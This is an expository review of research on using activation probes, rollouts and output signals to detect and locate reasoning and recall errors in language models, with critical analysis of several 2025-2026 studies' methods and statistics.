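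A single error score doesn't give enough information to decide what to do after a warning. Subhnil and colleagues sorted wrong traces by restarting the model from many points along each one and counting how often it reached the right answer. Some problems were beyond the model's ability from the start. In other traces, the model could still have succeeded from every point they checked, so another attempt might work. In a third group, the model could still have succeeded until one step put the right answer out of reach.

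On Qwen3-8B, a probe for final correctness had an AUROC of 0.81, but at a cut-off of 0.5 it failed to flag 81 per cent of the traces ruined by one step and nearly the same share of traces on problems beyond the model's ability. It also missed 47 per cent of the traces that another attempt might have fixed. A second probe, trained differently on the same activations, reversed the first probe's ranking by scoring ruined traces as worse than recoverable ones. Neither score indicates how far back to restart, and restarting a trace ruined by one step from any point after that step is nearly useless.

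## Detecting a wrong step without predicting a wrong answer

Restarting a failed attempt from the right place requires identifying the step that went wrong. A probe for whole-trace correctness, like the one Yuan and colleagues trained, scores only the final answer. The evidence so far is discouraging for probes that recognise wrong steps, both for finding where a solution failed and for predicting a wrong answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes that recognised a false earlier result almost perfectly but could not predict whether the model's answer would be wrong. Subhnil and colleagues found that no single probe located the step that ruined a solution more accurately than a rule based only on the solution's length.

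### A planted error in an arithmetic problem

Suppose a model is asked how much a worker has left after earning $20 an hour for 12 hours and paying 25 per cent of their pay in tax. The solution takes three steps: 20 × 12 = 240, 25 per cent of 240 = 60, and 240 − 60 = 180. An experimenter then changes the 240 in the model's earlier reply to 2,400, without mentioning the change, and has the model continue. If the model uses the false figure, it will calculate a tax of 600 and answer 1,800. If it goes back to the hourly wage, it can still reach 180.

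Goel and colleagues generated 500 problems of this kind, each with two to four steps, from twelve templates. They kept a clean version of every problem and made 900 corrupted versions with five types of error, for 1,400 traces in all. In the wage problem, they would change 240 to 241 (off by one), 2,400 (ten times too large), 32 (adding instead of multiplying) or 240 cents (wrong unit), or take 75 per cent in tax instead of 25. A program calculated every value, so the labels did not depend on anyone's judgement.

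The probe was a logistic regression on the model's activations, trained to separate corrupted contexts from clean ones. It read either the last token of the prompt or the average over all tokens. Goel and colleagues then calculated two AUROCs from its scores:

detection = P(a corrupted context scores higher than a clean one)

failure prediction = P(a corrupted case that ends wrong scores higher than one that recovers)

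A corrupted case counts as ending wrong only if the model solved the clean version, so that the planted error is a likely cause. The two AUROCs can differ completely. A probe that gives every corrupted context a score of 0.99 and every clean one 0.01 detects perfectly, but it can't rank the corrupted cases among themselves, so its failure prediction is 0.5. The results for five model variants were close to that extreme:

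| Model | Detection, last token | Detection, average of tokens | Failure prediction | Detection by best token-probability measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

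Goel and colleagues predicted that a score that stayed high over several steps would be a better sign of failure than a single high peak, but neither separated failures from recoveries. Asking the models for a confidence rating didn't help either. The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and answers at both ends were wrong about equally often.

### Surface cues

At layer 0, before the model has done any computation, the last-token probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. In these models, a token's vector at layer 0 depends only on the token, and the clean and corrupted prompts end with the same one, so the probes had identical inputs in both conditions and could not have scored anything else. Goel and colleagues nevertheless take the score as evidence that the signal comes from computation rather than from the tokens themselves. AUROC rises by about 0.4 one layer later, which is the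 first point at which attention can bring in the digits of the false result. That rise could occur whether or not the model had detected an error in those digits.

The average over all tokens is a better test because it includes the false result itself. On Qwen2.5-3B, a probe using this average reached an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0. No processing has happened at that layer, so the probe amounts to a weighted count of the words and digits in the prompt, and the planted errors must be partly detectable from those alone. For example, a result ten times too large has an extra digit, and a wrong unit may add a word that the clean version lacks. Goel and colleagues suggest that the average picks up later tokens, which the network has processed after the corruption, but this can't explain the result at layer 0.

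The later layers raise AUROC on this model from 0.91 to about 0.99, which cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 9 per cent to about 1 per cent. Some of that gain probably reflects arithmetic the model has done.

A stronger control was to train the probe on four types of error and test it on the fifth. AUROC was lowest for off-by-one errors, ranging from 0.916 to 0.992 across models, and perfect for wrong units and wrong magnitudes. The probe therefore hadn't just learned a separate cue for each type. The types might still share a surface cue, since the templates draw their numbers from fixed lists and a false result may simply be an unusual number. For example, 241 would stand out in a template whose correct results are all round. Repeating this control at layer 0 with averaged tokens would show how much such cues explain.

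Near-perfect scores warrant this suspicion. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that probes distinguished three styles of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy, but only because the tasks differed in format.

### Why the failure score is hard to interpret

The failure scores come from the probe that Goel and colleagues trained to detect planted errors. They did not train a separate probe to distinguish failures from recoveries. An AUROC of 0.5 therefore shows that the detection score does not predict whether the model recovers, but the activations might still contain that information.

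*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* suggests that a model's activations can help predict whether an altered reasoning step will lead to a wrong answer. The researchers took questions that a model had solved, altered one step of its chain of thought, and made the model continue from there. They trained probes directly on this outcome, and a linear probe on Gemma-2-9B reached an AUROC of 0.78. However, they pooled three datasets in which altered steps led to wrong answers 4, 22 and 41 per cent of the time. A probe could score well above chance just by recognising the dataset, so the signal within any one dataset may be weaker.

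Outside thinking mode, the models in Goel and colleagues' experiment also solved only 23 to 31 per cent of the problems that had no planted error. This is surprisingly low for short arithmetic problems. By comparison, Llama-3.1-8B solved 55 per cent of GSM8K in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. Qwen3-4B's replies to corrupted problems averaged 18 tokens, which leaves hardly any room for working.

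With so few problems solved, the planted errors could spoil only a few answers. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, but its figures for Qwen3-4B, 29.1 and 27.9 per cent, differ by only 1.2 points. Both figures are consistent with a test on 86 problems, where an 8-point drop is a net loss of about seven answers. If the failure test compared seven failures with 79 other cases, an uninformative score would fall between 0.28 and 0.72 in 95 per cent of such tests. The five reported values are closer to 0.5 than one would expect from so small a test, so there may have been more cases, but the paper does not give the number.

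The labels are also doubtful. Goel and colleagues describe the comparison group as cases that recovered, but their formula includes every other corrupted case, even problems that the model gets wrong either way. If the formula is taken literally, those problems would make up most of the group. The scoring also accepts answers within 1 per cent of the correct one. In the wage problem, a model that uses 241 instead of 240 ends with 180.75, which counts as correct even though the model never corrected the error.

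A correct answer does not necessarily mean that the model dealt with the planted error. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) points out that a model may answer from the question alone and ignore the written steps. In that case, the error could not affect the answer.

Thinking mode lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 12.8 per cent on clean problems and 1.2 per cent on corrupted ones. Goel and colleagues conclude that chain of thought widens the gap between detection and behaviour. But the replies to corrupted problems averaged only 90 tokens, which is very short for this mode. A token limit may have cut off the reasoning before the answer, as seems to have happened in some of the experiments on whole traces.

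### Acting on a flag

Goel and colleagues tried three responses when the probe flagged a step. Reprompting adds an instruction to recheck the work. To replace the prior step, the model writes it again and continues from the new version. In branching, the model writes four versions of the current step at different levels of randomness, and the software keeps the one with the lowest probe score.

An intervention rescues an answer if it turns a wrong one into a right one, and breaks it if it does the reverse. Added up over the five types of error, the counts for 65 traces by Qwen2.5-3B were:

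| Response to a flag | Rescued | Broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacing the prior step | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| Branching | 4 | 1 | 3 |

According to the paper's abstract, reprompting and replacement both break about as many answers as they rescue, but in these traces reprompting changed nothing. Goel and colleagues prefer branching, mainly because it rescued four answers and broke none on Llama-3.1-8B. This is weak evidence, because if each change were equally likely to help or hurt, all four would be rescues one time in 16. Branching also takes roughly ten times as much compute, and without a comparison against picking one of the four versions at random, it's unclear whether the probe's score helped.

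Replacement worked best on wrong units, where it corrected seven answers and made one correct answer wrong. On wrong percentages, it corrected two answers and made four correct answers wrong. Goel and colleagues suggest choosing the response based on the type of error, but this would require a classifier they have not built, and they had only 9 to 16 traces of each type.

After replacement, the probe flagged 32 to 39 per cent of the corrupted traces instead of 96 to 100 per cent, but accuracy barely improved. Goel and colleagues infer that what the probe detects may not be the direct cause of the wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that removing a planted error should at best restore the clean accuracy, which was only a few points higher.

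Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, works out when acting on a flag is worthwhile. Suppose a retry repairs a share R of wrong answers and damages a share D of right ones. If a share π of the N flagged answers are wrong, retrying all of them changes the number of right answers by

N × [πR − (1 − π)D]

This is positive only if π > D / (R + D). If retries repair 10 per cent of wrong answers and damage 20 per cent of right ones, more than two thirds of the flags must be correct. If they damage only 5 per cent of right answers, the threshold falls to one third.

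Passing this threshold doesn't guarantee a large gain. Hegde used a detector that reads only the text, on GSM8K solutions by LLaMA-2-7B, a weak model by current standards. Almost 88 per cent of the 540 answers it flagged were wrong, but retries corrected only 12.3 per cent of wrong answers, and no policy improved accuracy significantly. Even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have led to corrected answers on only about 66 of the 1,319 questions. Better detection can't make up for retries that rarely work, though stronger models may correct more of their mistakes.

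### Finding the step after which recovery fails

Researchers know where an error is when they plant it, but when a model makes its own mistake, they have to decide which step counts as the error. A model can write something false and correct it later, so the first false statement isn't always the right choice. Subhnil and colleagues instead looked for the step after which the model could no longer reach the right answer.

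They studied the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 in thinking mode on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, with at least four attempts at each. They split every trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. In each wrong trace, their restart points were the original problem, the ends of the first two steps, and then the end of every second step. From each point, the model wrote 8 or sometimes 16 new continuations, called rollouts. The share that reached the right answer estimates V_t, the model's chance of still succeeding after step t. The failing step is then the first t for which

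V*_t = max(V_t, V_t+1, …, V_T) ≤ 0.1

where T is the last step. Suppose the success rates at six successive restart points are 0.75, 0.5, 0, 0.375, 0 and 0. The zero at the third point does not count, because the model could still succeed from the fourth. Recovery fails at the fifth. Using the maximum matters because rollouts are noisy. If the true chance of success is 20 per cent, eight independent rollouts will all fail about 17 per cent of the time.

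The same success rates separate the three types of wrong trace introduced earlier:

| Type of wrong trace | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap: success rate never above 0.1 | 56% | 53% |
| Ruined by one step | 39% | 38% |
| Near miss: still recoverable at the last point checked | 5% | 9% |

A capability gap means only that almost none of the rollouts succeeded, so more attempts or a different method might still solve the problem. Rollouts can't replace a probe in ordinary use, since counting the successes requires knowing the right answer.

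Subhnil and colleagues then trained probes to find the failing step without rollouts. The probes were small transformers that read activations from two layers at every step, so they were far more flexible than a linear probe. Among other differences, some were trained with the failing step itself as the label, some with the rollout success rates, and some only with whether the final answer was right.

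The comparison was a length rule, which always picks a step at the same relative position:

t = round(f × (L − 1))

Here L is the number of steps and f is a fraction fitted on other problems. With f = 0.75, the rule picks step 14 of a 20-step trace. It works fairly well because failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70 per cent of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75 per cent for the 8B model. The table shows how often each method came within two steps of the failing step:

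| Labels used in training | Model | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing step | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Rollout success rates | 4B | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Final answer right or wrong | 4B | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Rollout success rates | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The length rule's score varies because the test traces differ. Training the probe on the failing step itself brought it closest to the rule, but it still scored lower in all ten runs. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one version of the training and by 1.7 points in another, though the confidence interval for the smaller gain included zero. On about a third of the traces, either the probe or the length rule was right but not both, so combining them might do better than either alone.

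The final-correctness probe's score hardly changed at the failing step. For the 8B model, the predicted chance of a right answer was 3.5 percentage points lower there than at the trace's other steps, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar position. For the 4B model, there was no difference between the failing step and steps in a similar position. There is little sign of a sudden fall in confidence that could be used as a signal to go back.

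These results may understate what the activations contain. A misalignment in the data made the probes read each step up to 512 tokens too early, and in about half the traces the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier one. The labels are also noisy. The study's two sets of rollouts disagreed about the type of failure in 84 of the 815 traces they both covered. Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels matter more than the misalignment. They also point out that which step counts as the failing one depends on what happens later in the trace, so a monitor reading an unfinished solution may not have enough information to identify it.

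Looking for the first false step avoids that last problem, though such a step may be harmless. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, track how the activations change from step to step and look for an abrupt departure from the pattern of correct reasoning. On familiar data, their method beat the alternatives they tried. The version that transferred well to new models and datasets requires labels showing which steps of the trace are correct, which is what a detector is supposed to find out. Without those labels, the method did badly on new data.

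Estimating whether another attempt is worthwhile may be easier than finding the right place to restart. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier on completed wrong traces to distinguish failures caused by a capability gap from those caused by one wrong step. Its AUROC was 0.72 for the 8B model, compared with 0.67 for the best method that didn't use activations. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, address a similar question using statistics from several failed attempts at the same problem, without access to the model's internals.

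### Interpreting a high score

A high score from a step detector is a good reason to check the earlier results with a calculator or a trusted source. A reliable check does no harm if the score was a false alarm, but a retry can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The chance that a wrong step leads to a wrong final answer depends heavily on the task, so the detector's score for a step does not measure that chance. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altering a number in one step made Gemma-2-9B's final answer wrong 3.9 per cent of the time on GSM8K, but 64.5 per cent of the time on a harder set of arithmetic problems. A perfect detector would flag every altered step in both sets, despite this difference. The chance also depends on the model. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), planted mathematical errors reduced accuracy by 18 per cent on average and affected small models most, while DeepSeek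 v3.2's accuracy fell only from 98 to 92 per cent.

False facts may be harder to recover from than false sums. A model that has wrongly written 2,400 for the worker's wages can calculate them again from the question. If it wrongly writes that Thabo Mbeki was born in 1943, it can't get the right year from the question about his age. On the exam questions in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, misleading steps produced wrong answers in 7.5 per cent of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7 per cent in global facts, the highest of 29 subjects. The researchers attribute such differences to how hard each subject is for the model, so the figures don't isolate the effect of recall. Still, a flagged fact in a subject the model knows poorly probably deserves more attention than a flagged sum.

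A low score is not evidence that the solution is sound. In 67 per cent of the wrong solutions that Hegde examined, every equation was true. In one problem, a farmer's ducks lay 16 eggs a day and she eats three of the eggs. The model began by multiplying 16 by 3. Its arithmetic was correct, but there was no reason to multiply those numbers. Goel and colleagues inserted errors into single steps of an otherwise correct plan, so their results do not show whether a probe would detect a wrong plan.

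## Whether activations separate recall from reasoning

Recall errors and reasoning errors may need different detectors, since the direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from trivia failed on word problems. Software that switches between two detectors has to identify which kind of question the model is answering. Some researchers report that a single direction in the activations is enough to do this. But recall and reasoning questions usually also differ in vocabulary, subject and length, so a probe could sort them without detecting anything about how the model finds its answer.

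### A direction from recall to reasoning

The main evidence comes from Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, read the residual stream at the last token of each question, and took a difference of means:

r = average over reasoning questions − average over recall questions

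The two groups are defined by the kind of question, not by whether the answer is right, so a position along r does not indicate whether the model is making a mistake.

The reasoning questions included problems from GSM8K and translations of them into other languages. The recall questions included PopQA questions, which ask for facts about named entities, and the humanities part of a Chinese exam. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, supplied both kinds. GPT-4o scored each MMLU-Pro question from 0 for recall to 1 for reasoning, and those above 0.5 counted as reasoning.

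The two groups fell mostly on opposite sides of a boundary, and the separation was clearest in the middle layers. Within MMLU-Pro, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's score and a question's position along r was 0.84 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B. This result is the most informative because the questions share a benchmark and a format. Programming problems, which need both recall and reasoning, lay near the boundary.

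Hong and colleagues then steered the models by adding α·r to the activations at one layer. They used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative one for recall questions, and chose its size on separate validation questions. Accuracy before and after steering, in per cent, was:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
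| Gemma2-9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

Including the two multilingual sets, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 cases and stayed the same in two. However, the researchers chose the sign of α from the known type of each question, so these results don't show that software could choose the sign from the activations.

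They also don't report what happens when the same procedure uses random directions. That comparison matters most for their test on 184 MMLU-Pro questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly, and whose activations lay on the opposite side from GPT-4o's label. Moving the activations to the labelled side corrected 21 per cent of the answers, but since every answer was already wrong, no disturbance could lower the score. In a similar test on another model, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* reports that random directions corrected 31.7 per cent of wrong answers on average. Those questions had only two to four options, which makes chance corrections more likely, but 21 per cent is still not clearly better than chance.

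The results in the table are stronger evidence, because steering could also have made correct answers wrong. But the models could write only 200 tokens per answer, so a direction that made them more concise might have raised accuracy by letting them finish their answers.

Hong and colleagues also steered the models on GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with numbers and other details changed. Steering away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on these versions than on GSM8K itself. The researchers suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly remembered it. If so, a question's type doesn't reliably indicate how a model answers it. Alternatively, the models' performance on the altered problems may just be easier to disrupt. Steering in random directions would again help test this.

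### How the questions got their labels

GPT-4o was instructed to score the MMLU-Pro questions partly by their surface features. It had to add 0.5 if a question contained numerical values, add 0.3 for each calculation step, and subtract 0.4 if the answer appeared verbatim in science textbooks. A one-step calculation with numbers therefore scores 0.8 and counts as reasoning, but it drops to 0.3 and counts as recall if letters replace the numbers. A direction fitted to these labels may therefore partly detect digits.

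Three of the researchers also scored 100 questions by hand, and their average scores agreed well with GPT-4o's (rank correlation 0.85). But they followed the same instructions as GPT-4o, so the agreement doesn't show that scores based on those instructions measure reasoning.

The problem is clearest in legal questions. One example in the instructions asks whether a building's owner must compensate an injured neighbour. According to the instructions, answering it takes several steps of reasoning, but it scores 0.35 because humanities questions supposedly lean towards memorisation. Software trained on such labels would use the detector for recalled facts on a question that requires applying the law.

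Benchmark categories can mislead too. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of an MMLU question on logical fallacies that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The question is about logic, but it mostly tests whether the model remembers a term.

Subject matter is another possible cause of the separation. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics* (2025) reports that six scientific topics formed linearly separable groups in the activations of 11 models. If most physics questions need calculation and most history questions don't, a direction that separates physics from history will also appear to separate reasoning from recall. Hong and colleagues reply that reasoning questions from different subjects and languages fall on the same side. This rules out language as the whole explanation and weakens the case for subject matter, but the separation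 could still come from digits in the questions, since translation leaves them unchanged.

### Sorting the questions by their words

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured how much the text alone gives away. In a first comparison of MATH-500 with PopQA, the length of the question separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.994. Nabi then drew 200 reasoning questions from MATH-500 and GSM8K and 200 recall questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, and matched the two groups by length. The results for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, were:

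| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length of the question | 0.66 |
| Words in the question | 0.991 |
| One direction in the activations | 1.00 |
| Full linear probe | 1.00 |
| Probe trained on random labels | 0.48 |

The random labels show that the probe wasn't simply memorising its training examples, but a classifier that only weighs word frequencies did almost as well. Subhnil and colleagues set a useful standard before testing their own probes. They would credit a probe with using information in the activations only if its AUROC beat the best method without activations by at least 0.05. Here the lead is 0.009, and the word-frequency classifier scored so high that even a perfect probe would have led by less than 0.05, so a fair test needs questions that are harder to sort by their words.

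A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested features that seemed specific to reasoning by inserting a few of the tokens that activated them most into text that contained no reasoning. This significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

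### What the format controls show

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format* compared three types of reasoning with each other, not with recall. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. LogiQA 2.0 represented deduction (drawing necessary conclusions from premises). ARC-Challenge represented induction (generalising from examples), although its school science questions also depend on recalled facts. αNLI represented abduction (looking for the best explanation of two observations).

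A linear probe at layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. Each type came from a single benchmark, however, so a probe that recognised the benchmark would have scored the same. To remove the effect of format, the researchers predicted each activation vector h from the benchmark's name, the number of options and the length of the response, and kept only the remainder:

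remainder = h − predicted h

A new probe trained on the remainders was about 33.5 per cent accurate, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. The paper concludes that format explains all of the separation.

This control can't support that conclusion. The benchmark's name and the type of reasoning are the same label, so the prediction includes each group's average activation. Subtracting the prediction leaves all three groups with nearly the same average, and logistic regression can't separate balanced groups whose averages are identical. The probe would therefore have fallen to chance even if the original separation had come entirely from reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that this step may remove real signal, and propose that future work remove only the effects of the number of options and the response length.

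The result of another control looks wrong. A classifier given only the number of answer options reportedly scored 33.3 per cent. It should score about 67 per cent, because only αNLI has two options, so the classifier could identify every αNLI question and guess between the other two benchmarks. The number of options isn't the probe's main cue, though, because the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly when the researchers dropped αNLI.

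The researchers also tested whether the separation affects how the model reasons. They compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and 42.5 per cent of the traces best matched the intended type. They call this close to chance, which would be about 33 per cent. A 9-point lead over 750 questions is unlikely to be luck, but the subject matter of the questions could explain it. In the steering test, moving the activations from one type towards another corrected 40.0 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 31.7 per cent for random directions. With at most 15 questions, that difference is about one answer, so the test is too small to rule out an effect specific to that direction.

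The experiment therefore shows that perfect separation is weak evidence when each label comes from a different dataset, but it doesn't show that format alone causes the separation. Nabi's data have the same weakness. Hong and colleagues partly avoid it by comparing questions within MMLU-Pro, but their two groups of questions also differ in digits and subject matter.

### Asking for the same fact in two ways

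A better test would use the same fact in both kinds of question. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, came close. They built pairs of prompts from facts about countries. In one pair, the recall prompt asks for the capital of France, while the reasoning prompt gives Paris as the capital, places France in Europe, and asks for the continent Paris is on. They also used puzzles in which the model works out the grammar of an unfamiliar language. In Qwen2.5-7B, they looked for components that were more active in one kind of task and then disabled them:

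| Components disabled | Recall accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

Unlike Hong and colleagues, Fartale and colleagues included a random control, and their results are consistent with separate mechanisms. But they used only 30 prompts of each kind, so a drop of 15 percentage points means four or five questions. The paper is also inconsistent about where the mechanisms lie. It places recall in the early layers and reasoning in the late ones, but its cross-validated list puts layers 1, 2 and 18 under reasoning and layer 25 under recall. The example pair of prompts isn't well matched either. The reasoning prompt is longer, starts with "If" and asks for a different answer. It also supplies both facts, so the model doesn't need to recall anything.

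Four versions of a question would separate the need to recall a fact from the need to calculate:

| | No calculation | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Model must recall the fact | Barack Obama was born in 1961. Thabo Mbeki was born in which year? | Barack Obama was born in 1961. Thabo Mbeki turned 30 in which year? |
| Prompt supplies the fact | Thabo Mbeki was born in 1942. Thabo Mbeki was born in which year? | Thabo Mbeki was born in 1942. Thabo Mbeki turned 30 in which year? |

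All four prompts contain a birth year, end with the same words and ask for a year. The probe could still use the phrase "turned 30" to identify which ones need a calculation, so researchers should train it on some phrasings, people and kinds of fact and test it on others. They should run the same test on a classifier that uses only the words. If the probe is clearly more accurate, the activations contain information about recall or calculation that is hard to get from the wording alone.

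The design would also show whether the two kinds of error need separate detectors. Suppose a model gives 1943 as Mbeki's year of birth and 1973 as the year he turned 30. Its arithmetic is right, so the wrong date probably caused the second error. If it answers 1942 and 1982, the error is probably in the addition. Researchers could train a detector on wrong dates in the direct questions and apply it to the calculations. If it caught the errors caused by wrong dates but missed the errors in addition, that would be strong evidence for separate detectors. A steering test on the same questions should compare the chosen direction with many random ones, tune them all the same way, and use hundreds of questions instead of 15.

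### Choosing a detector by question type

Even with good detectors, the benefit of switching depends on how often the software chooses the right one. Suppose each detector catches 60 per cent of the errors it was trained for but only 10 per cent of the other kind, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct answers. If the software picks the right detector for 90 per cent of wrong answers, it catches

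0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%

of the errors. If it picks correctly only 70 per cent of the time, it catches 45 per cent. Running both detectors on every answer and accepting a flag from either would catch 64 per cent, if they make their mistakes independently, but would wrongly flag 19 per cent of correct answers instead of 10.

Nabi's results suggest that questions as different as trivia and school mathematics can be told apart by their words alone. A developer who uses activations anyway should recheck the classifier whenever the model changes. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained further with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. A newly fitted probe still separated the questions perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was only 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. The developer therefore can't assume that the old direction still works on the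 new model, although this comparison doesn't show how badly it would perform.

Questions that need both recall and reasoning are harder to handle, because one label can't describe an answer that recalls a date and then subtracts it. A detector could instead examine each step. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that looks for factual errors in individual steps of a chain of thought. It averages the activations over a step's tokens at each layer and tracks how that average changes between layers. The researchers say the signal doesn't just reflect how complex a step is. If that holds up, a detector could check the recalled facts within a calculation without first classifying the whole question as recall or reasoning.

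## What hidden states add to the model's visible output

Before adding an activation probe to a product, a developer needs to know how many errors it would catch that simpler methods would miss. Token probabilities, the text of the answer and disagreement between repeated answers are all available without activations. If these signals already rank correct answers above wrong ones reliably, a probe with a high AUROC may add almost nothing.

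*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) gives an extreme example. On HaluEval, a common set of right and wrong answers, one of the paper's probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 on Llama-3.3-70B. But comparing each answer's wording with the reference answer reached 0.98 without using a language model. When Llama wrote its own answers, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.62. The wording comparison can't serve as a detector, because it needs the right answer, but it shows that the original test was measuring differences in wording.

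On another set, HaluBench, two probes reached 0.91. A classifier trained on several statistics of the answer tokens' log-probabilities, such as their minimum and variance, reached 0.76, while the average log-probability alone reached 0.56. The probes therefore led the classifier by 0.15 and the average by 0.35, so more than half of the larger lead came from using a weak baseline.

### Conditional gain

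The conditional gain is the improvement from adding activations to a detector that already uses the output:

conditional gain = AUROC(output + activations) − AUROC(output)

It depends on whether the probe and the output make the same mistakes. In this invented example, a higher score means that an error is more likely:

| | Output score | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
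| Wrong answer 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Right answer 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Right answer 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The output scores, probe A's scores and probe B's scores each order three of the four wrong–right pairs correctly, so each has an AUROC of 0.75. Adding probe A's scores to the output scores leaves the AUROC at 0.75, because both rank the second wrong answer below the first right one. Probe B is no better than probe A on its own, but adding its scores to the output scores instead raises the AUROC to 1, a conditional gain of 0.25.

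### Two cybersecurity tasks

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured the conditional gain on two tasks with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The recall task uses ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. The model reads an entry's name and description and has to supply its identifier, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection. The other task is answering multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

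A recall answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that was in neither the prompt nor the catalogues, so the labels catch invented identifiers but miss real ones used wrongly. For example, answering CWE-79 for SQL injection would count as right because CWE-79 exists, even though it refers to cross-site scripting. By this measure, 8 per cent of Qwen's recall answers and 4 per cent of Llama's were wrong, compared with 18 to 19 per cent of their multiple-choice answers.

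Li and colleagues divided the output-side information into five blocks, one of which describes the prompt:

| Block | Recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Identifiers in the response | Chosen letter |
| Form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths and shared words |
| Text | Full response | Text of the chosen option |
| Generation | Token probabilities, agreement between samples, stated confidence | Probabilities of the four letters, agreement between samples |
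| Prompt | Prompt text and type of task | Question and all the options |

They combined the blocks by stacking, which trains classifiers in two stages. First, a separate logistic regression turns each block into an error score. Then another logistic regression learns how much weight to give each of the five scores. To add the activations, the researchers gave this second-stage classifier a sixth score, from a linear probe on a layer about 70 per cent of the way up the model. The five output scores stayed the same, so any change in AUROC came from the probe.

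The researchers used cross-validation to produce the scores that trained the second stage, and they tested the finished detector on separate prompts.

The last column of the table shows the fall in the share of wrong–right answer pairs that the detector ranks incorrectly. For Qwen's recall answers, the probe cut this share from 1.11 to 0.95 per cent.

| Model and task | Output | Probe alone | Both | Conditional gain | Fall in misordered pairs |
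|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response included | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 | 17% |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals for all five gains are above zero. The probe alone did much better on recall than on multiple choice, but adding it to the output helped far less on recall. The percentage reductions in misordered pairs are much closer across the two tasks, which suggests that the recall gain is small mainly because the output alone left few misordered pairs to correct.

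When Li and colleagues added Llama's full response to the baseline's text features, the gain from hidden states on multiple choice fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Llama usually explained its choice, with a median response of 886 characters, and the original baseline had ignored the explanation. Qwen's median response was a single letter, so its gain barely changed, from 0.0289 to 0.0277.

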